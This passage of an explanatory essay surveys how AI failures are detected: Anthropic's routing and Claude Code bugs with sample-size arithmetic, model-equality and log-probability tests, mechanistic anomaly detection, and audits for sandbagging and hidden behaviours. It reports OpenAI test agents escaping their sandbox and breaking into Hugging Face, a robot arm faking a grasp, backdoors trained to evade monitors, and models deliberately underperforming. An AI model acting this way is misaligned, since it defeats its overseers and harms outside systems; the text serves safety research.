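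The references to goblins and the flattery were avoidable in this sense, as the earlier models demonstrate. They better fit what Fourie calls accidental causes, in which separate chains of events combine in a way that nobody planned. Developers rewarded one personality and also reused model outputs, which together put references to pigeons in the training data. Fourie is right that nobody can foresee every such combination, but developers can correct the ones they find.

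### Errors that may be artefacts

Sometimes it is unclear whether an odd answer is an error. Changing the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. Such changes seem to contain not just noise but patterns, invisible to people, that also occur in real pictures and help to identify them. When researchers trained a second network only on altered pictures labelled with the first network's apparently wrong answers, it classified many ordinary photographs correctly. Critics reply that the labels had passed on what the first network had learned.

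Besides real patterns and noise, observers may encounter artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch although the horn does not change. This can mislead people who do not know about the effect, but anyone who understands it can use the drop in pitch to work out the train's speed. Some of a network's strange classifications may likewise be artefacts that contain useful information nobody yet knows how to interpret.

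This is a good reason not to discard every pattern that people cannot see, especially in fields such as protein folding, where networks have outperformed human experts' methods. But when there is an agreed standard, a classification that violates it is still a failure. For example, a driverless car has failed if stickers on a stop sign make it treat the sign as a give-way sign, whether the cause was noise, an artefact or a real pattern.

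### Systems that never worked

The arguments about goblins and pandas concern systems that do most of their job well. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics and policymakers too readily assume that AI systems work this well, and that deployed systems often do not work at all. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One person it flagged went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transport authority continued with a facial recognition project after a trial reportedly had an error rate of 100%.

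Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, selected from a database of reported incidents, and found many kinds of failure. Some developers made engineering mistakes, some systems broke down in conditions their makers had not expected, and some sellers exaggerated what a product could do. Other systems were built for impossible tasks, such as predicting whether someone is a criminal from a photograph of their face. The cases all predate ChatGPT, and because the database collects failures, it cannot show what share of AI systems fail.

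They also criticize three obvious definitions of a working system. The first is that it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is that it performs as the seller claims, but the seller may have promised too little to solve the buyer's problem. The third is that it meets the expectations of everyone concerned, but this would bring in every ethical objection to AI. They settle for a list of ways a system can fail, which is incomplete but easier to check.

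Comparing a "criminality" detector with its previous version would not expose it, since neither version can do what its makers claim.

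## Catching faults in running language-model systems

Comparing versions is more useful when a model that used to work well gets worse, but even then the fault can be hard to detect. When three bugs affected Anthropic's models in August 2025, the company had benchmarks, a record of the models working well and millions of users, but it still needed about a month to find and fix the first bug.

### Three bugs at once

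That bug appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic was preparing servers with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to these servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among servers caused the software to misroute more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

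Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two bugs. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens, the words or parts of words from which a model builds its text. The answer to a question in English could then contain Thai characters. The other bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens leave out the most probable one. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

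The bugs affected different models at different rates, so users' reports contradicted each other. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. Suppose every user sends 20 messages. If the software chose a new server for each message, about 15% of users would get at least one answer from a wrong server, and few would get more than one. If it always kept users on their first server, 0.8% of them would get all 20 answers from a wrong server, and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing was between these two cases. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many.

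Users noticed the problem but Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks did not reveal it, which made it a gray failure. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This hides a fault, just as the thermostat hid bad insulation by keeping the tank at 50 degrees. Suppose a healthy model makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a faulty one in 20%, and both correct nine mistakes out of ten. The share of failed tasks then rises only from 1% to 2%. An observer who also counted the corrected mistakes would see a rise from 10% to 20%.

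Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones users have not reported, so engineers often could not examine the faulty answers. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which seemed harmless.

### How many requests it takes

Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks before an update and 77% after it. The observer gives each version different random tasks, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Statisticians call these two numbers the significance level and the power. If the success rates are p and q, each version needs about

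n = 2.8² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

tasks. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 standard deviations, which keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. For 80% and 77%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900.

With only 500 tasks per version, the chance of detecting the difference is about 21%.

A fault is much harder to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose the right servers fail on 5% of requests and the wrong ones on 25%. If 0.8% of traffic goes to the wrong servers, the average failure rate rises from 5% to 5.16%. Detecting this rise takes about 295,000 requests from before the change and as many from after it, and somebody has to judge whether each one failed. If 16% of traffic goes to the wrong servers, the average rises to 8.2%, and about 940 requests from each period are enough.

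The same figures may explain why the early complaints looked like normal variation. Suppose users normally make 1,000 complaints a day, and complaints rise in proportion to failures. With 0.8% of traffic affected, the number rises to about 1,032. If complaints arrive independently, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 32, so the bug raises it by only about one standard deviation. A CUSUM chart would need about ten days to detect that. Real complaints also rise and fall with news and product launches, which would make detection slower. With 16% of traffic affected, there would be about 1,640 complaints a day, and the increase would be obvious without a chart.

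### Pairing tasks and splitting traffic

Much of the noise in a benchmark comes from some tasks being harder than others. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) removes this noise by giving both versions of a model the same tasks and looking only at those where the results differ. Suppose the old version solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 770. The old version solves 65 tasks that the new one fails, and the new one solves 35 that the old one fails. If neither version were better, each of these 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. The old version would then win 65 or more of them only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version is very probably worse. If the two versions had instead been given different sets of 1,000 tasks, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 5% of the time.

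If the versions disagree on a share d of the tasks, the number needed is about

n = 2.8² × d / (p − q)².

With d = 10%, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 870 tasks instead of 2,900. For a model that solves about half its tasks, Kübler and colleagues calculate that pairing cuts the variance of the difference to about a fifth. They also recommend dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since these cost money and don't help detect a degradation. In one large benchmark, they could remove almost half the tasks and keep most of the useful ones.

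The observer has to check the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Even an unchanged model can therefore solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. These chance disagreements should go both ways about equally often, while a real degradation makes more tasks go from solved to failed than from failed to solved.

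In a test by Kübler and colleagues, storing and processing some of a model's internal numbers less precisely lowered its score by 0.79 percentage points. Under the paired test, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance was about 1 in 59,000. The researchers report that the test can detect falls as small as 0.3 points. By the formula above, an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small requires about 87,000 tasks if the model's two versions disagree on 10% of them, and about 17,000 if they disagree on 2%.

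Pairing helps less when only a few requests go wrong, because most pairs then compare two healthy answers. Splitting the traffic by server works better. The observer compares a failure rate of 25% with one of 5%, and needs only about 46 requests from each group. If the wrong servers receive 0.8% of traffic, the observer needs about 5,800 requests in all to collect 46 from them.

| Comparison | Requests or tasks per group |
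|---|---|
| 80% and 77% success, different tasks | 2,900 |
| 80% and 77% success, same tasks, 10% disagreement | 870 |
| 0.8% of traffic affected, all servers together | 295,000 |
| 16% of traffic affected, all servers together | 940 |
| Wrong servers against right ones | 46 |

The observer has to think of the right way to split the traffic. An observer who splits it into 100 groups, without knowing which is faulty, also needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. A Bonferroni correction raises the number of requests needed from 46 to about 110, which is still a small number.

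Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. If it sends test tasks through the same routing as real requests and records which server answers each one, it can tell working servers from broken ones without reading anyone's conversations. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

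### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Users began to complain about Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model had not changed, and programs that used it directly were unaffected.

| Dates (2026) | Change | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less before answering, unless users changed the setting | It seemed less intelligent |
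| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | It forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction told Claude to write less | Its programming got worse |

As in 2025, the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

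Anthropic deliberately reduced the amount of reasoning because its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which it thought was a good tradeoff. It had misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality, and it restored the old setting after many of them disagreed.

The deletion of reasoning was an ordinary bug. The program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to save time and money when people resumed old sessions. Instead, it repeated the deletion at every later step. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. A test could catch it only by leaving a session idle for over an hour and then continuing for several steps. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than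 a week.

The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 words in a final answer. It passed several weeks of tests before release. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models they tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, like one abnormal result among a healthy patient's 20 blood tests. The drop in both models makes chance less likely, though both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, because removing one line would do little harm.

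InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted towards changing code straight away instead of studying it first. Tracking such behaviour can help detect faults early, because the way Claude works can change before its results do. However, a change in the tasks people gave Claude could have caused some of the shift, and Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims.

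Users are good at detecting faults only when they are watching the system. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. OpenAI's search for goblins also began with users' complaints.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It also promised to broadly evaluate every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to test the effect of each line. Changes that might reduce quality will go through longer trials and reach users gradually.

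### Comparing outputs instead of scores

Customers usually can't see which version of a model their provider is running. They can look for changes by comparing the model's outputs, even for questions with no right answer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared services with reference copies of the models they claimed to offer. Their test sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers from each. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, when the service returns only text). The distance between the service and the copy is then

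average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose the copy answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the copy agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both had the same distribution, the distance would be zero, apart from chance variation. To allow for chance, the observer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original sets.

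With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as less precise numbers or a hidden watermark with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a related test, which according to *DiFR* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the copy. The test scores each answer by how highly the copy ranks its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall at any place among the copy's scores. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also considers a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a different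 model, which makes the change harder to detect, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests. *DiFR* contrasts both tests with checks in which the service and the copy use the same random numbers, so the auditor can compare their choices directly.

### Tracking a single token

Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these probabilities. Because the probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, they repeat the request and compare the averages from two periods.

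They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a small algebra benchmark and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The margin over the algebra benchmark could be chance, but the new method is much cheaper. At the prices they assumed, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the benchmark and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

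Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of the changes, so they set a very high threshold of 12 standard deviations above the recent average. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details. Because the method compares each day with the one before, it is good at finding sudden changes but likely to miss slow ones.

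Only 23% of the services they could reach reported probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the chosen token. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the model's choices are. If the model's internal scores for two tokens differ by g, the odds in favour of the higher one are

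e^(g/T).

In an exact tie, g = 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model moves g to 0.05, then at T = 1 the odds are e^0.05 and the split is about 51 to 49, which is hard to detect. At T = 0.01 the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the second token almost disappears. A prompt without a tie doesn't help at this temperature because the model gives the same token before and after the change.

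Such ties are common, partly because of rounding. An observer can find them by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping the prompts whose answers differ. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days, collecting three answers a day to each of up to five such prompts. They found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

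This test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing bug in its early weeks. With 15 requests a day and 0.8% of traffic affected, only about one request every eight days would have reached the wrong server. The test would have missed the problems with Claude Code entirely, because the test sends prompts directly to the model, which had not changed.

A detected change also doesn't necessarily make a service worse. Together AI's replacement was a newer model with about twice as many parameters, so it may well have been better at most tasks. In another case, only the text attached to the probabilities changed, which Chauvin and colleagues think was a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in success at programming tasks and found that it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in those differences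 (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart although both did badly, because there are many ways to give a wrong answer. Even a perfect relation would not have shown which of two versions was better, since Gao and colleagues measured only the size of the difference. A sensible procedure would be to run a cheap check every hour and, when it finds a change, compare the two versions on the same tasks.

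### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Comparing outputs or scores may reveal little about an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, because the harm may come from its actions during a task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in internal cybersecurity evaluations left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence of events.

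| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service. Staff find that someone has gained control of it, and take it offline |
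| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to other activity by agents in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face's incident and informs the company |

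OpenAI therefore learned that its agents were involved about nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The alert on 19 July concerned a different set of actions, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

The earlier alerts show that detection can fail even after an alert. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the evaluation responsible but let it continue. The evaluation asked agents to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked normal. After the alert on 5 July, staff repaired the service, but incident-response leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other.

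OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If missing a real problem is 1,000 times as harmful as pausing needlessly, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real problem is above about 0.1%.

OpenAI also had monitors that examine the reasoning a model writes down while it works, but they mainly covered employees' use of programming agents, not research tests like these. The company has since extended them to training and evaluation, and says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied closely, and it does not show how often the monitors would raise false alarms or whether they would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

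## Checking whether a correct output was produced in the normal way

A monitor that looks for bad results will miss a system whose results only look good. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* (2023) describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

A correct output can come from an unreliable process. Suppose a model has correctly reported the temperature of a heated tank 1,000 times by reading a thermometer. This record is a good reason to trust the next report only if the model still reads the thermometer. If it has started copying "20 degrees" from an old note, the next report may happen to be right, but the earlier successes are no longer evidence for it.

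### The diamond in the vault

In 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed a way to detect such cases, called mechanistic anomaly detection. He explains it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* with a story about a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The proposal has three steps:

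1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations produce the prediction in those cases. Christiano calls this the normal reason.
3. When the model predicts a picture of the diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation applies. If it does not, raise an alarm.

Suppose a diamond normally keeps appearing on video because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but that explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms changed.

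Ordinary anomaly detectors look for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. A model may process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, or an unusual input in the normal way. (Suhr and colleagues use "mechanistic anomaly" in a different sense, for a change in the process that generated the data.)

The second step is the hardest, and ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. A large model may also produce the same prediction for many reasons, and the observer may not know which are bad. Christiano suggests assuming that the bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. The observer then flags a new case if its prediction depends on reasons that together account for no more than ε of the trusted cases.

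For example, suppose four separate reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. With ε = 1%, the observer flags new cases that depend on the last reason. With ε = 10%, the observer also flags those that depend on the third, even if that reason is harmless. A larger ε is safer if some of the trusted cases involve tampering, but it causes more false alarms.

Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid being shut down or changed, and then behaves differently once people rely on it. Both kinds of behaviour would use the same parts of the network, so the detector would have to notice that those parts work together differently.

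### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the tank's model calculates

reported temperature = a × thermometer reading + b × number in the note,

and training has set both a and b to 1. In the trusted cases the thermometer reads about 20 and there is no note, which counts as 0. Then somebody unplugs the thermometer, so that it reads 0, and leaves a note that says 20. The model still reports 20, and if the water has not changed, the report is correct.

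An observer can look for the difference in two ways. The first is to compare the two products inside the model, which are (20, 0) in a typical trusted case and (0, 20) in the new one, a distance of √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28. The second is to make many small random changes to a and b and see whether the reports for the two cases rise and fall together. Here they do not, because changing a affects only the trusted case and changing b only the new one.

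| Case | Thermometer | Note | Report | Distance from a trusted case | Correlation with a trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Thermometer unplugged | 0 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 0 |
| Half from each source | 10 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Hot tank | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 1 |

The model processed the hot tank normally, but the hot tank is further from the trusted case than the report that comes half from the note. Correlation separates the two correctly. T-squared, which takes the usual scatter into account, would make that report stand out more, but the hot tank would still look unusual.

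### Distances between activations

In a real network, these products correspond to the activations, the numbers each layer calculates on the way to the output. The simplest detectors apply T-squared to the activations, using trusted inputs as the records of normal behaviour. They usually give its square root, called the Mahalanobis distance.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to improve on this by estimating how much different parts of a network contributed to its output. Its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Evaluating a batch of new cases together worked better than judging them one at a time.

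Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe a larger set of experiments with two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder.

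On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.976 to 1. Results on other subjects were much more mixed. For questions about city populations and text sentiment, the average areas with Llama were 0.49 and 0.53, about as good as guessing, even though Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. No detector worked well across all tasks and both models.

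Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored these questions separately. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average area of 0.83 when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed, so it did no worse on the questions where checking the answer would have revealed nothing. But the tasks and triggers were simple and artificial, and the results varied so much that they are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in practice.

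Detectors of this kind are also weak against deliberately planted faults, because whoever plants the fault can train the model to keep its activations looking normal while the fault is active.

### Attribution to trusted cases

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this weakness by randomly changing the parameters, as in the tank example. The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians use to measure how a model's behaviour on one case relates to its behaviour on another.

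1. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters, keeping them close to the trained values and favouring versions that still do well on one set of trusted cases.
2. After each change, calculate the model's loss on the new case and on each case in a second trusted set. The loss is low if the changed model still gives high probability to the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer.
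3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new case correlate with those on each trusted case.
4. Combine the correlations into one score, for instance by averaging them. A low score means that the trusted cases do not account for the model's behaviour on the new one.

The changes to the parameters are largest in directions that barely affect the trusted cases. To see why this matters, let g and h be the rates at which the losses on two cases change when the parameters move in a given direction. The covariance of the two losses is approximately the sum, over all directions, of

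gh / (βλ + γ),

where λ measures how sharply the loss on the trusted cases curves in that direction, and β and γ are settings. A fault that leaves normal answers intact must mostly use directions in which λ is small. Trusted cases respond little in those directions, so their losses have little in common with those of a case that sets off the fault.

In the tank model, changing b does not affect the trusted cases, so the method would change b more than a. If its changes to b are three times as large as its changes to a, the correlation for the report that comes half from the note falls from 0.71 to 0.32, and the report becomes easier to detect.

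Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this reasoning on a network with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared rates of change for normal images, and 1,605 to account for the same share for images that set off a planted fault. They caution that larger networks may behave differently.

They then tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are faults that someone plants in a model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. For image classifiers they used seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, in 25 combinations, with the attacker altering 5% of the training images. They scored each defence with the Defence Effectiveness Rating:

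rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images + 1) / 2.

A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points scores 0.96, while one that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of the new method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. When the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing.

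The main result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. The researchers turned scores into alarms using the threshold that gave the best rating, both for their own method and for the two existing methods that also needed one. An observer who has not seen the attack cannot choose a threshold this way. The 0.93 also comes from the best of three versions, though the weakest still averaged 0.89.

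In tests on language models, they compared the method with four detectors based on activations. The table shows areas under the ROC curve for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, after the longest training they tried for each fault.

| Planted fault | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag sets it off | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
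| The user being a software engineer sets it off | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag sets it off, and training hides it from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In all three cases the faulty model answered with the same hostile sentence, so anyone who read the output would have noticed. A test on a model with the Alice and Bob quirk is more relevant to checking correct outputs, because the model answers "True" or "False" under either name. The method separated the Alice cases from the Bob cases perfectly. But this version compared all the new cases with each other, the questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the task was arithmetic, where simpler detectors had also done very well. Testing the method on the population and sentiment questions would be more informative.

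The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 for a model with 8 billion parameters, while the activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector with a low threshold first, then using attribution only on the cases it flags. This would save time, but a fault trained to evade the activation detector might never reach the second check.

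Somebody also has to supply trusted cases in which both the answers and the processing are normal. In one image test, the area for the version that averages correlations fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted cases contained the attack's trigger.

### New routes that are harmless

The main objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that a model may process a new input in a new way without anything being wrong. ARC raises this objection with its diamond example. Suppose that in every trusted case, the diamond stayed on camera because nobody tried to steal it. A robber then arrives, and the model proposes a clever defence that keeps the diamond safe. The diamond now stays on camera for a new reason, the defence, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. In a comment on the 2022 Alignment Forum version of the post, Vaniver argues that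 in the typical important case, people want something done for unusual reasons.

If harmless cases of this kind greatly outnumber harmful ones, even a perfect detector of new processing would raise mostly false alarms. This could happen with the attribution method, which, with a modified score, was also fairly good at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this as a strength, but for an observer looking only for faults, many of those images would be false alarms.

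Christiano replies that a model restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful, because it could carry out plans no human understands as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason. For some purposes, such as catching a model that turns against its users, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. This works only if they have time and can judge what they find. Christiano acknowledges that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

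His preferred reply is to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. In the trusted cases, the two sensors agree because the diamond is there. They still agree for that reason if a clever defence stops the robber, but if the robber tampers with both sensors, they agree because of the tampering. The observer should therefore check whether the usual cause still explains the agreement, and ignore what happened before that cause. This would let the detector accept new defences and still flag tampering. But it needs a workable definition of an explanation, and ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it had one.

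### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

An observer who knew what every part of a model did could examine each new route and decide whether it was harmful. But recording everything inside a system is not enough to gain this knowledge, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple computers. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors without error. Because engineers already knew how the processor worked, Jonas and Kording could also check whether the methods explained it correctly.

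In one experiment, researchers removed a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of nearly half the transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another near half stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and these ones carried out operations that only one of the games depended on. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the processor had "Donkey Kong transistors".

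Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, including some real features such as the clock signal, but did not work out how the processor handles information.

This is a reason for caution in interpreting the parts of a neural network, though it does not prove that better methods would fail. It matters less for mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not require the observer to understand each part. The experiment did correctly show that the games relied on partly different transistors. But to decide whether such a difference is harmful, the observer still needs to know more about what the parts do.

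### Audits of models with planted faults

The detectors described so far are given the input that triggers the fault. An auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it usually has to find the fault without that input, which ARC expects to be much harder. Theoretical results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain planted faults.

Researchers measure how well auditors perform by planting faults for them to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran such an exercise without telling the auditors what had been planted. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic built on this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by adding healthy models with odd habits, to test whether auditors would raise false alarms.

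One team produced five models. Two of them were sandbagging, which means they deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three healthy ones. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, as many as they would have by accusing every model.

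Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the healthy models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. They stress that one team and a handful of models are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Deliberately planted sandbagging may be harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident.

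In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made larger comparisons possible. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

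| The agent's tools | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

Tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn it into a correct guess. A tool that works well when researchers test it alone may therefore help little in an audit.

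Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. When the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing, the tool's advantage over chat largely disappeared. The success rates therefore depend heavily on which models the benchmark includes. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none, as the human auditors had done three times out of three.
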